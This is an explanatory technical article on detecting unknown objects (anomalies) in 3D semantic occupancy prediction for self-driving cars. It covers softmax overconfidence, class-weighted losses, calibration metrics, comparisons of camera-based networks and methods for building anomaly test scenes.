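# Out-of-distribution detection for 3D semantic occupancy prediction in autonomous driving

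## What an occupancy network predicts and where unknown objects go wrong

3D semantic occupancy prediction is a computer vision task developed mainly in research on self-driving cars. A neural network, called an occupancy network, divides the space around a car into small cubes, or voxels. It labels each voxel as empty or as one of a fixed set of classes it was trained on, such as road, car and vegetation, which are its known classes. Roads also contain things outside these classes, such as a mattress or a loose dog, and these are called anomalies. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to identify input that is unlike the network's training data. In occupancy prediction, such input is mostly anomalies.

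Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, ran their occupancy network on images of city streets they recorded with a ZED Mini camera. In one scene, a box lies on the road. The network had no class for it and labelled it "motorcycle". Their method, OccOoD, also includes a separate anomaly detector, which gave the box a high anomaly score.

The researchers picked that one picture, so it proves only that the failure can happen, but they also saw the failure on their test scenes. CGFormer, a camera-based network that does well on ordinary scenes, often labelled animals and garbage bags as a rare class such as bicycle or motorcycle, with high confidence. A year later, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) showed in *ProOOD* that OccOoD itself labelled a piece of clothing as a bicyclist.

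### From images or laser points to labelled voxels

Most camera-based networks follow the same sequence, which *Dr.Occ* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes. An image encoder first turns each camera image into a grid of feature vectors. A feature vector is a list of numbers that summarises what the network has computed about a location, in the image or later in 3D. Locations that the network treats as similar tend to have similar vectors, so some anomaly detectors measure the distances between vectors.

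The network then needs depth, because a pixel gives an object's direction but not its distance. A small box nearby and a large one far away can cover the same patch of image. Many designs estimate depth themselves at low resolution, but Dr.Occ takes a depth value for every pixel from MoGe-2, a separate pretrained model.

With depth in hand, the network can lift the image into 3D. For a pixel at image position (u, v) with depth d, the 3D point in front of the camera is

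x = d · K⁻¹ · (u, v, 1)ᵀ

where K is a matrix that holds the camera's focal length and image centre. The camera's known position and rotation then carry the point into the coordinates of the car, and the pixel's features go to the voxel around that point. In Dr.Occ this forward pass fills only about 30% of the grid. A second pass runs the other way: it starts from the voxels and gathers matching features from the images. A depth error at this stage puts the features of the box in the wrong place, before any question of its name comes up.

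The network then completes the scene by filling in hidden voxels from patterns in its training scenes. For example, a camera captures only the near side of a parked van, so the network has to predict the far side. It has plenty of patterns to draw on for a van but may have none for a box on the road, so the hidden part of an anomaly is presumably the least reliable part of the prediction. SemanticKITTI, the dataset behind much of this research, scores hidden voxels too, while *Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) scores only voxels that both the lidar and the cameras observed.

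Finally, to label each voxel, the network gives every class a raw number called a logit. A logit has no fixed scale and is meaningful only relative to the logits of the other classes at that voxel. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The probabilities are positive and sum to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

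In an invented example with only three classes, a voxel on the box gets logits of 5 for motorcycle, 2 for car and 1 for fence. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7. Softmax divides each by their sum, which gives 93.6% for motorcycle, 4.7% for car and 1.7% for fence. Logits of −1, −4 and −5 would give exactly the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A high probability therefore means that motorcycle scored well above the other classes, even if the object looks little like a motorcycle.

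A lidar sensor measures distance with laser pulses, so a network that uses lidar has no depth to estimate and little lifting to do. *SemanticKITTI* (Behley, Garbade and colleagues, 2019) defines a task in which the input is a voxel grid from one scan and the output is the completed and labelled scene. An input voxel counts as occupied if it contains a laser return. The dataset's correct answers come from overlaying later scans from the same drive, because the laser records the hidden sides of objects as the car moves past them. Each voxel takes the majority label of the points inside it, and a voxel without points counts as empty. The dataset leaves out voxels that the sensor never sees from any position, such as the inside of a wall.

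The SemanticKITTI grid extends 51.2 m ahead of the car, 25.6 m to each side and 6.4 m in height. At 0.2 m per voxel, it has 256 by 256 by 32 voxels, or about 2.1 million. A box 0.6 m on a side fills roughly 27 of them. About 90% of an occupancy grid is empty, according to Zhu et al.

There are 19 classes. Five cover the ground (road, parking, sidewalk, terrain and other-ground), five cover vehicles (car, truck, motorcycle, bicycle and other-vehicle) and three cover people (person, bicyclist and motorcyclist). The other six are building, fence, pole, traffic sign, vegetation and tree trunk. *Towards 3D Object-Centric Feature Learning for Semantic Scene Completion* (2025) also counts "empty", which gives 20 possible labels per voxel. The human annotators used 28 classes, including "other-object". Behley and colleagues dropped that class and "other-structure" from training and testing because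 their contents were too few or too varied. This was reasonable for a labelling benchmark, but a network trained this way has no label for a solid object outside the 19 classes. It can only label the box as "empty" or as one of the 19 classes, none of which fits.

*Occ3D* has a catch-all label, "General Objects", for things such as trash cans, but it proved hard to learn. On the part of the benchmark built from Waymo's driving data, the best camera-only network of 2023 reached an overlap score of 6.26% on General Objects, against 28.09% on vehicles and 67.99% on road. Those networks are now old, but better ones would have a more basic limit, because they would still learn the catch-all class from the odd objects that happen to be in the training data.

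### Why the industry wanted occupancy

Occupancy networks were attractive because they let a car treat an obstacle as solid without having to name it. Ashok Elluswamy, then on Tesla's Autopilot team, explained this at a 2022 workshop on autonomous driving with the example of a pickup truck that looked like a fence (*CVPR'22 WAD Keynote*, Elluswamy, 2022). Tesla's network for moving objects recognised the truck while it was moving, but stopped classifying it as a moving object after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes. Tesla had planned to use its occupancy network only for static things like walls and trees, so both networks could miss a vehicle.

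Tesla used one network for all objects. It took in images from eight cameras and predicted the probability that each voxel was occupied, whatever the cause. Elluswamy showed it detecting a trash bin that flew out in front of the car and a strange vehicle that the moving-object network could not classify. In Elluswamy's view, control did not require the object's type, only the information that "this volume of space is occupied" and the object's speed.

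Academic researchers had similar reasons for predicting occupancy. Tian and colleagues argue that the usual alternative, a 3D bounding box around each detected object, loses the shape of things like the arm of a construction vehicle, and that detectors with preset categories typically miss uncommon objects.

Semantic occupancy adds a class list back to occupancy prediction, but some groups leave it out. *DIO* (Diehl, 2025) argues that a predefined set of classes can limit a vehicle's robustness to unusual objects, and favours occupancy without classes. *TriO* (Sykora, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), a model from the self-driving company Waabi, uses camera, lidar and radar to separate any obstacle from the drivable surface, without human labels. Such a model can't mislabel a box as a motorcycle, because it has no motorcycle class.

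The role of occupancy inside cars has also shifted since 2022 at Tesla, which ships its self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, June 2026) describes one large network that takes in camera video and other inputs and directly produces steering and acceleration. The network can also produce extra outputs, including 3D reconstructions of the scene, which engineers use to inspect its behaviour. Sawyer Merritt, summarising an earlier talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), lists 3D occupancy among these outputs and adds that they do not drive the car. A wrong voxel label matters most directly in vehicles whose planning software reads the labels. In a system like Tesla's, it would mislead the engineers who use the occupancy output as a diagnostic.

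### What can happen to the box

The network may mark the box on the road as occupied but give it the wrong class, as happened in the street scene. This may do little harm if the only goal is to avoid collisions, since a car should avoid both boxes and motorcycles. But the class can still matter to the planner. Elluswamy noted that semantic classes can help with the control strategy, and that a car needs to predict where occupied space will move next. If the box is labeled "motorcycle", for example, the planner might predict that it will move away, and brake later than it should. This is an inference about planners in general, since Zhang and colleagues tested labels and anomaly scores and did not test driving.

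It is worse if the network marks the box as empty. The planner then receives free road where there is a solid object, so the main benefit of occupancy prediction is lost. Some anomaly detectors can't correct this error. OccOoD gives every voxel that the network predicts as empty the lowest possible anomaly score, which prevents false alarms in free space but also hides any object the network missed. It's hard to tell from the published figures how often that happens. On ordinary SemanticKITTI scenes, OccOoD's network has an intersection over union of 46.83% for occupied space, meaning that 46.83% of the voxels occupied in either the prediction or reality are occupied in both. Much of the error probably lies in hidden regions and at slightly misplaced surfaces, so the figure is a poor measure of how likely the network is to miss a box in plain view.

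Ideally, the network predicts that a box is occupied and the detector flags it as an anomaly. The detector gives each voxel or lidar point an anomaly score, which is higher when the method rates an anomaly as more likely. Engineers choose a threshold, and anything that scores above it is flagged. Flagging doesn't correct the label. The box in the street scene was still labeled "motorcycle" in the occupancy output despite its high anomaly score, so the vehicle would need a rule for which of the two to act on. A single object can also have mixed results, with some of its 27 voxels flagged, some mislabeled and a few missing.

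### Unknown objects, rare objects and bad sensor data

A network's input can be unfamiliar for three reasons, and each calls for a different response. The box is an unknown object, and no label on the list is right for it, so the useful output is an alarm at the box's location.

A motorcyclist is a rare but known object, because its class is on the label list. Behley and colleagues had more than 100,000 lidar points for the class, far fewer than for road or vegetation. Researchers call such rare classes tail classes, and Zhang and colleagues report that they make up under 2% of samples in SemanticKITTI. The correct output for a motorcyclist is the label "motorcyclist" with no alarm. A detector that flags everything the network handles badly would also flag real motorcyclists, and each of those flags would count as an error.

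A sensor can degrade even when every object in the scene is familiar. Elluswamy pointed out that sun glare, a dirty windshield or a raindrop can spoil a camera image. Lidar returns also become sparser with distance and in bad weather. In these cases there may be no unknown object to locate, and the sensible response is to put less trust in the sensor or in a whole region of the grid.

The literature does not always distinguish between these situations. Zhang and colleagues list discarded furniture, potholes and sudden fog among the hazards, but the synthetic scenes in their tests contain inserted objects. *ProOOD* describes OCCUQ, another 2025 method, as aimed mainly at sensor failure. Good results in fog are weak evidence that a method can detect unknown objects such as boxes, and vice versa.

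### The standard measures

Researchers judge the labels themselves by intersection over union (IoU). For one class this is

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the voxels that the network correctly gave to the class, FP those it wrongly gave to the class, and FN those it missed. The occupied-or-empty score of 46.83% above is the same calculation with all classes merged into "occupied".

Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average of the class scores, with every class weighted equally, however few voxels it has. The network in OccOoD reaches an mIoU of 16.80% on SemanticKITTI, with class scores as different as 60.87% for road and 1.00% for motorcycle. Anomalies have no class of their own, so a network can raise its mIoU while still mislabeling every anomalous object. CGFormer combines good accuracy on ordinary classes with poor anomaly detection, which suggests that this problem occurs in practice.

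Anomaly scores need their own metrics, such as AuROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AuROC is the probability that a random anomalous voxel scores higher than a random normal one. Random scoring gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

Precision is the share of flagged voxels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous voxels that the detector flags. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, and the area under the curve summarizes it in one number. If a detector flags 100 voxels and 20 of them belong to the 27-voxel box, its precision is 20% and its recall is 74%. Lowering the threshold might catch the remaining seven, but it usually also causes more false alarms elsewhere on the road.

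## Finding out why anomalies are labelled as rare classes

How to fix a mislabelled box depends on why the network mislabels it. Correcting the logits afterwards may work if the training loss favours rare classes, but it won't help if a bad depth estimate puts the box's features in the wrong place.

CGFormer has confidently labelled animals and garbage bags as bicycles and motorcycles. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration, meaning that the network's confidence does not match how often it is right. Several other causes are possible, some supported by a proof, some by measurements with photographs, and some only by inference. A full explanation has to cover both the rare label and the high confidence, and most of the candidates cover only one.

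### Better labels, worse anomaly detection

The evidence comes mainly from comparing three camera-based networks: SGN, from *Camera-based 3D Semantic Scene Completion with Sparse Guidance Network* (Mei, Yang and colleagues, 2023); CGFormer, from *Context and Geometry Aware Voxel Transformer for Semantic Scene Completion* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024); and the network introduced in *VoxDet* (Li, Yu and Alahi, 2025). The table also includes MonoScene, an older network.

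The anomaly scores come from VAA-KITTI, a set of 500 SemanticKITTI images with synthetic anomalies. Each score is an AuPRC_r, the area under the precision-recall curve when a detection within r = 1.2 m of the anomaly counts as correct.

| Network | mIoU on SemanticKITTI (%) | AuPRC_r in the OccOoD paper (%) | AuPRC_r in the ProOOD paper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoScene | 11.08 | 4.31 | – |
| SGN | 14.01 | 27.10 | 22.93 |
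| CGFormer | 16.63 | 7.36 | – |
| VoxDet | 17.77 | – | 14.02 |

CGFormer and VoxDet both label known classes better than SGN but have lower anomaly scores. CGFormer's is just over a quarter of SGN's. The two papers report different values for SGN, so the anomaly scores are comparable only within a column. SGN also beats VoxDet on the two other test sets in Zhang and colleagues' *ProOOD*, including one with real anomalies, where SGN scores 11.32% and VoxDet 5.89%.

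However, CGFormer and SGN have nearly the same AuROC, at 64.09% and 65.40%. The large gap appears only in AuPRC_r, which is more sensitive to normal voxels with very high anomaly scores and tolerates small position errors.

The table does not show that accuracy itself harms detection, since MonoScene is the least accurate network and also has the lowest anomaly score. In *EAT*, Wei, Wang and Zhang (2023) report that, for photographs, a classifier's ability to detect OOD images is not strongly correlated with its accuracy on known classes. They present this as evidence against an earlier claim that a good classifier is automatically a good detector.

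Besides their high accuracy, CGFormer and VoxDet share a method of lifting image features into 3D in the ProOOD experiments. Both use estimated depth and attention layers, while SGN uses MonoScene's simpler projection. CGFormer and VoxDet also share an author, Zhu Yu. They are therefore not independent cases, and their lifting method could explain some of the pattern.

### How far confidence exceeds accuracy

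The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an engineer sorts the voxels into M bins by confidence, which is the probability of the winning label. For each bin, the engineer then compares the average confidence with the share of labels that are correct:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of voxels in bin m, |Bₘ| is the number of voxels in that bin and N is the total number of voxels. The bin's accuracy is acc(Bₘ), and its average confidence is conf(Bₘ). If a network labels 100 voxels with 90% confidence and gets 60 right, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 30 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated network has an ECE of zero.

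On VAA-KITTI, Zhang and colleagues report an ECE of 51.10 for SGN's class labels and 57.49 for its tail classes. Read as percentages, these mean that confidence and accuracy differ by more than 50 percentage points on average. The ECE for geometry, which concerns only whether a voxel is occupied, is 4.93. Most of the grid is empty and probably easy to label as empty, which would keep that figure low.

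These numbers support the general claim of overconfidence but are weaker evidence about anomalies. VAA-KITTI scenes consist mostly of ordinary roads, buildings and trees, so known classes probably account for most of the 51.10. The ProOOD paper says that anomalies severely worsen calibration, but its table has no value for the same scenes without anomalies. The paper also omits the ECE formula and the number of bins.

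It is unclear whether the tail-class figure covers voxels that truly belong to a tail class, such as real bicycles, or voxels that the network labels as one. Only the second reading would include a garbage bag labelled "bicycle" and so indicate how far to trust that label. The table also has no ECE for CGFormer or VoxDet, so it can't show that they are more overconfident than SGN.

### No label for "none of these"

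The simplest cause is that softmax has no option outside the 20 possible labels, so an anomalous voxel always receives one of them. This certainly happens, but it explains only why the label is wrong. Softmax could also give each label a probability of 5%, which would indicate uncertainty and make the anomaly easy to detect.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially constructed class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. In networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, the extra class's score eventually exceeds those of all the original classes as inputs move farther from the training data.

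There is also experimental evidence from photographs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers with an extra "outlier" class, using a separate collection of OOD images. Compared with training the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for the same images, the extra class reduced the false alarm rate from 53.19% to 41.13% on a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, but hardly changed AuROC. An occupancy network would need its own outlier examples, and the result would depend on how closely they resembled the objects it later had to detect.

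### Confidence far from the training data

A theorem by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, explains how a network can become more confident as its input becomes stranger. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input x plus a constant:

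f(x) = Vx + a

Now multiply the input by a growing number α. After some point αx stays in one region forever, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, the difference between the logits of classes k and j is

α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

where vₖ is the row of V for class k. If class k has the largest value of vₖ · x, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on these differences, so the probability of class k approaches 100%. With two classes and a lead of α, for example, the winner has 73% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 5. The proof requires that no two rows of V are identical within a region, which is a mild condition, and it holds for almost every starting input.

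Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to soften probabilities, does not change the limit, because the lead still grows without bound, only more slowly.

The theorem does not apply directly to a car's camera images, because pixel values have a maximum and so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Its proof covers convolutional, fully connected and residual layers, but not the attention layers in CGFormer and VoxDet. It also does not predict which class will score highest, so it can't explain why anomalies would be labelled as bicycles.

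The same paper does contain measurements on real images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains ten classes such as airplanes and horses, had an average confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images. Its average confidence was still 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, for which it had no correct label. The researchers then scaled up noise images until the network was 99.9% confident and clipped them to the valid pixel range. The network remained more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped images.

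Training that penalised confidence on noise images and slightly altered versions of them lowered average confidence on the house numbers to 26.3%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday objects in the same style as CIFAR-10, average confidence stayed at 76.4%. An anomaly on a road is probably more like the CIFAR-100 case, since it is an ordinary object in a familiar setting. These experiments measured overconfidence on unfamiliar photographs, so its role in occupancy networks is an inference.

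### Few examples of rare classes

Bicycles and motorcycles each make up 0.03% of the labelled voxels in SemanticKITTI, compared with 15.30% for road and 39.3% for vegetation. *ProOOD* argues that the features of rare classes are sparse and vary widely, so a network may assign uncertain voxels to them. A few scattered bicycle examples, for instance, could leave a large region of feature space with no evidence against the label "bicycle".

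This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. ProOOD computes the variance of each class's features during training, so publishing those values would be a simple test. If bicycle features were no more scattered than car features, the argument would be much weaker.

Experiments on photographs provide indirect support. In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained one classifier on the balanced CIFAR-10 dataset and another on a version whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest. When they used the highest softmax probability to detect OOD images, the unequal class sizes reduced AuROC from 85.86% to 72.28%. In a plot of a related model's features, OOD images overlapped heavily with rare classes such as horse and ship but were well separated from common ones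 such as airplane.

Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) found the same overlap in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The overlap was smaller when they started from a network pretrained on a larger image collection. Pretrained image encoders might therefore help occupancy networks too, although the 3D part of the network would still be trained on few bicycles.

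Wang and colleagues suggest that rare classes resemble OOD images because both tend to produce low-confidence predictions. This overlap would make a detector raise false alarms on real bicycles, but it does not explain why the network confidently labels a garbage bag "bicycle".

### Weighting the training loss towards rare classes

A network can reach a low training loss while failing to recognise bicycles, because they fill so few voxels. To counter this, engineers often give errors on rare classes more weight. For a voxel whose true class is y, ordinary cross-entropy loss is −log q_y, where q_y is the probability the network assigns to y. The weighted version multiplies this loss by a class weight w_y, giving −w_y log q_y.

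The effect of the weights follows from a short derivation. Consider a group of training voxels that look identical to the network, and let pₖ be the share of them that truly belong to class k. The network has to give all of them the same probabilities, so its average loss is

L = −Σₖ wₖ pₖ log qₖ, with Σₖ qₖ = 1

To find the minimum under this constraint, add λ(Σₖ qₖ − 1) to the loss and set the derivative with respect to each qₖ to zero. This gives −wₖpₖ/qₖ + λ = 0, so qₖ = wₖpₖ/λ. Since the probabilities sum to one, λ must equal the sum of all the products wⱼpⱼ. Therefore

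qₖ = wₖ pₖ / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ

Without weights, the best prediction is simply the true share pₖ. With weights, each share is multiplied by its class weight and rescaled.

Suppose that 60% of the voxels in such a group are road and 40% are bicycle. An unweighted network should predict "road" with 60% confidence. If road has a weight of 1 and bicycle a weight of 1.8, the weighted shares are 0.60 and 0.72, so the network should instead predict "bicycle" with a probability of 0.72/1.32, or about 55%. The label changes once the ratio of the bicycle weight to the road weight exceeds 60/40, or 1.5.

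The proof covers voxels like those in the training data and assumes that the network reaches the minimum of the loss. Extending the result to anomalies is an inference, because there are no training voxels from which to define pₖ. But the network uses the same final layer for every voxel, so a learned preference for bicycles could easily carry over to anomalies.

Weights can explain *high* confidence only if they are large. Taking logarithms of the result shows that weighting adds log wₖ to the logit of class k. In the earlier example of the box, the motorcycle logit of 5 produced a probability of 93.6%. If motorcycle had a weight of 1.8 and the other classes a weight of 1, removing the weight would lower the probability only to 89.1%, and the box would still be labelled as a motorcycle.

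If weights were instead exactly inverse to class frequency, bicycle or motorcycle would have about 510 times the weight of road. A voxel with only a 0.2% chance of being a bicycle would then get the label "bicycle" rather than "road", so a usable scheme needs a much smaller ratio.

Yu and colleagues state that CGFormer's cross-entropy loss is "weighted by class frequencies", so weighting is a plausible cause of its anomalies being labelled as rare classes. The loss functions in SGN's and VoxDet's training code also need to be checked before the difference between the networks can be attributed to weighting. If SGN uses similar weights, they can't explain why CGFormer detects anomalies so much worse than SGN does, and if VoxDet uses none, its poor detection must have another cause.

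Training may push a network towards rare labels even without explicit class weights. OccOoD's training includes a Lovász loss, a trainable substitute for IoU. When such a loss averages over classes, a rare class counts as much as a common one, as in mIoU.

A hypothetical scene shows how strong this pressure can be. It has 50,000 road voxels and 100 bicycle voxels, and the network labels them all "road". If the network changes 20 of these labels to "bicycle", 10 of them wrongly, road IoU stays at 99.8% while bicycle IoU rises from zero to 9.1%. Averaged over 19 classes, mIoU rises by almost half a point.

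This may partly explain why the more accurate networks detect anomalies worse. In the test results that *ProOOD* lists, SGN has an IoU of 0.40% on bicycles and 0.30% on motorcycles, compared with 3.70% and 1.30% for CGFormer and 5.10% and 5.60% for VoxDet. SGN may use these labels less often and therefore give them to fewer anomalies. IoU alone can't confirm this, because a low value can result from too few bicycle labels or from too many wrong ones.

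### Errors in depth and hidden regions

The network may also distort an anomaly before classifying it. CGFormer uses a depth map to select the visible voxels, which then gather features from the image. Further attention layers spread this information through the rest of the volume. If the depth is wrong, a garbage bag's features may spread over several metres or mix with those of the road behind it. The resulting shape could resemble a known object that is thin and irregular, such as a bicycle.

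VoxDet estimates each voxel's distance to the object's boundary in six directions and uses these distances to combine class information across the object. This should help with a parked car, whose voxels all belong to the same class. But if a few voxels of an anomaly look like a motorcycle, it might cause the model to label the whole anomaly as a motorcycle with high confidence.

Both mechanisms are inferences, and the published evidence is more general. Zhang and colleagues say that ProOOD depends critically on depth quality, because depth comes from a separate module whose errors pass into the rest of the system. In their examples of failures, small anomalies never appear in the occupancy output, and the method wrongly flags heavily occluded background as anomalous. They attribute the second failure to unclear boundaries during lifting.

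The test conditions may have put CGFormer at a disadvantage. Yu and colleagues designed it to use depth from a pair of cameras, and they describe depth from a single image as usually unsatisfactory. VAA-KITTI has no image pairs, so the tests used single-image depth. VoxDet lifts features in the same way as CGFormer, but it still had a higher mIoU than SGN (13.18% against 11.10%). Poor depth therefore did not cancel VoxDet's advantage on known classes, though it could have harmed its treatment of anomalies.

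### Do anomalies go to common or rare classes?

Research on photographs seems to contradict the observation about CGFormer. Miao and colleagues found that classifiers trained on unequal class sizes often put OOD images into common classes with high confidence. Images from rare classes also received higher anomaly scores than images from common ones. *ProOOD* describes both tendencies, stating that networks assign too many ambiguous regions to dominant classes and force anomalies into rare ones.

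The same network can confuse some anomalies with common classes and others with rare ones. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2025) sorts OOD training images by the total probability that a classifier gives to its rare classes. This separates images that resemble common classes, images that resemble rare classes and images that lean neither way. The procedure makes the three groups equal in size, so their sizes don't show how often each case occurs.

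Class weighting could also push anomalies towards rare labels, but the photo experiments do not settle this because their AuROC figures measure detection and do not show which labels the OOD images received. Wang and colleagues found that re-weighting slightly reduced AuROC, from 89.92% to 89.34%, in a classifier trained to be uncertain about OOD images. When used with Miao and colleagues' outlier class, re-weighting raised AuROC from 89.91% to 90.45%.

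An anomaly's size may affect its label more than class rarity does. In the unequal version of CIFAR-10, class size follows alphabetical order, so airplane is common and truck is rare for no visual reason. In SemanticKITTI, rare classes tend to be small objects, because class shares are measured in voxels and small objects fill few of them. Common classes such as road, building and vegetation cover large areas, and car is the only common class of compact, free-standing objects. If a network correctly recognises a garbage bag as a small object on the road, most of the labels that fit are therefore rare. It might label the bag "bicycle" because of its size and position, even if bicycles were as common as cars in the training data.

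### Counting the labels

Counting the labels that anomalous voxels receive would settle the question, but neither the OccOoD paper nor *ProOOD* publishes such counts. Both describe the tendency in words and show selected pictures, in which a bag labelled "motorcycle" is easier to notice than one labelled "road".

An engineer with a labelled test set can produce the table in an afternoon. The counts below, for 10,000 anomalous voxels, are invented, but the fourth column contains the real class shares in SemanticKITTI, taken from *ProOOD*.

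| Label from the network | Anomalous voxels (invented) | Share of those labelled occupied | Share of the class in SemanticKITTI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 4,000 | – | – | – |
| Road, sidewalk, parking, terrain | 2,100 | 35.0% | 36.7% | 1.0 |
| Vegetation | 1,200 | 20.0% | 39.3% | 0.5 |
| Building, fence | 600 | 10.0% | 18.0% | 0.6 |
| Car | 900 | 15.0% | 3.9% | 3.8 |
| Bicycle, motorcycle | 700 | 11.7% | 0.06% | about 190 |
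| Other tail classes | 500 | 8.3% | 2.0% | 4.2 |

With these numbers, both of the apparently conflicting claims would be true. The network assigns common classes to 80% of the anomalous voxels it marks as occupied, yet bicycle and motorcycle labels are about 190 times as frequent as their share of the dataset would suggest. The table also shows that the network missed 4,000 anomalous voxels entirely, which may be the more urgent problem for a vehicle.

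The comparison is more useful if the fourth column shows how often the network predicts each label on ordinary scenes, because overusing "bicycle" everywhere is a different fault from overusing it only on anomalies. Each row should also list average confidence, since an anomaly labelled "bicycle" at 35% confidence is much easier to catch than one at 95%. The engineer should also repeat the count by object, because a single bear can fill as many voxels as dozens of bags.

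The table then allows each cause to be tested separately. Subtracting log wₖ from each logit and counting again tests the effect of class weights without retraining. If most of the bicycle labels disappear, the weights were probably responsible. Training the network again without weights is slower but more reliable, since a real network may not reach the exact minimum that the derivation assumes.

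Comparing anomalies of different sizes would test whether the model labels large ones as cars or trucks and small ones as bicycles. Replacing the estimated depth with lidar measurements, while leaving everything else unchanged, would test the effect of depth. The depth test needs real objects on real roads, because a lidar scan contains no returns from an object that exists only in an edited image.

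## Assembling test scenes that contain unknown objects

Counting the labels that a model gives to anomalies requires scenes in which the anomalous voxels are marked. Ordinary occupancy datasets contain few suitable objects, and placing more on a motorway to record them would be unsafe. The main options are to record real objects, hold back a known class during training, simulate whole scenes, or insert synthetic objects into real images.

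Recording gives the most direct evidence, because the object, its shadow and its lidar returns are all real. It is also slow and expensive, and the recordings often come from a different car or city than the training data, which alone can change the result. In *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024) painted the same 25 kinds of object into three sets of street photographs. The area under the precision-recall curve for one detector, Mask2Anomaly, was 93.9% on Cityscapes, the dataset used to train its network, but 85.5% on IDD, recorded in India, and 72.8% on ACDC, which includes night scenes. The detector gave anomalous pixels high anomaly scores on all three datasets, but it also gave ordinary pixels higher scores in unfamiliar surroundings. A poor result on recorded objects may therefore come from false alarms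 on unfamiliar roads, even if the detector responds to every object.

Holding out a known class, such as trucks, requires no new recordings and gives accurate voxel labels. But the engineer has to retrain the network without trucks, so the test evaluates a different network from the one in the vehicle. Trucks also look much like other vehicles, so detecting them as unknown is weak evidence that the network would detect a mattress. If the loss merely ignores truck voxels during retraining, trucks still appear in the network's input. If the engineer relabels those voxels as "empty", the network learns that trucks are free space. Removing every training scene that contains a truck avoids both problems.

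### Simulated scenes in AnoVox

*AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) places 178 kinds of anomaly in the driving simulator CARLA. The anomalies include 33 animals, 53 household items, statues, falling trees and a hot air balloon. In each 20-second scenario, an anomaly appears somewhere along the car's route. Other simulated cars got stuck behind the objects, so the team rerouted them and gave them separate labels because their driving no longer matched the training data.

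The researchers argue that the training data should define what is normal. Many benchmarks treat a dog as an anomaly because "dog" is not on the class list, yet unlabelled dogs may well appear in the training images. A detector that doesn't flag them is arguably right. In a simulator, the team could specify which sensors, driving style, places, weather and road users counted as normal, and generate training drives without anomalies.

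The same engine renders both the anomalies and the street, so detectors can't find an anomaly by its pasted edges. Two existing detectors did badly on these scenes. RbA, which scores camera pixels, reached an AuROC of 57.3%, and REAL, which scores lidar points, reached 43.3%, worse than random guessing. However, both were trained on only 2,975 frames, and Bogdoll and colleagues saw better results with more training data.

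These results are weak evidence about occupancy networks, because the team scored pixels and points, then transferred the scores to voxels. For the camera detector, they used the simulator's exact depth after estimated depth did not work well enough. The voxel labels cover only surfaces that the sensors can see, so they cannot be used to test how a network fills in the hidden side of an object. The evaluation voxels are 0.5 m wide, barely smaller than a 0.6 m box, and small anomalies can disappear from the labels. Simulated images also differ from real ones, so a network trained on SemanticKITTI would need retraining before a fair test.

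### Painting an object into a street

Painting an unknown object into an image changes only a small patch and keeps the real road and the original camera. Zhang and colleagues built VAA-KITTI this way from SemanticKITTI images, using POC, a method by de Jorge and colleagues.

A segmentation model first finds a suitable surface from the prompt "the road", and POC picks a region of random size and position on it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then paints the requested object there. The segmentation model runs again to outline the object, and POC discards the image if it finds none. Finally, POC blends the painted image x′ with the original image x:

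x_new = (1 − m) · x + m · x′

Here m is the object's blurred outline, close to 1 inside the object and 0 well away from it. This restores details that the generator altered, such as lane markings, while keeping some of the shadow around the object.

Stable Diffusion adapts an object's size to some extent but tends to fill the region it is given. This tendency matters more in 3D, where an object's width in pixels and its distance determine its physical size. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a cat 140 pixels wide at a distance of 10 m would be 2 m wide. A newer generator might not help, because *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) reports that stronger models, such as Flux and Qwen Image, tend to be worse at producing objects that do not belong in a scene.

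A detector might also react to traces of the painting rather than to the object's novelty. To check for this, de Jorge and colleagues also painted known objects, including cars, people and bicycles, into their test images. A detector that flags a painted car as readily as a painted bear is probably reacting to those traces. The same control would reveal a detector that flags any compact object on the road, where POC puts almost everything. Zhang and colleagues describe no such control for VAA-KITTI, so a high score there could partly reflect artefacts.

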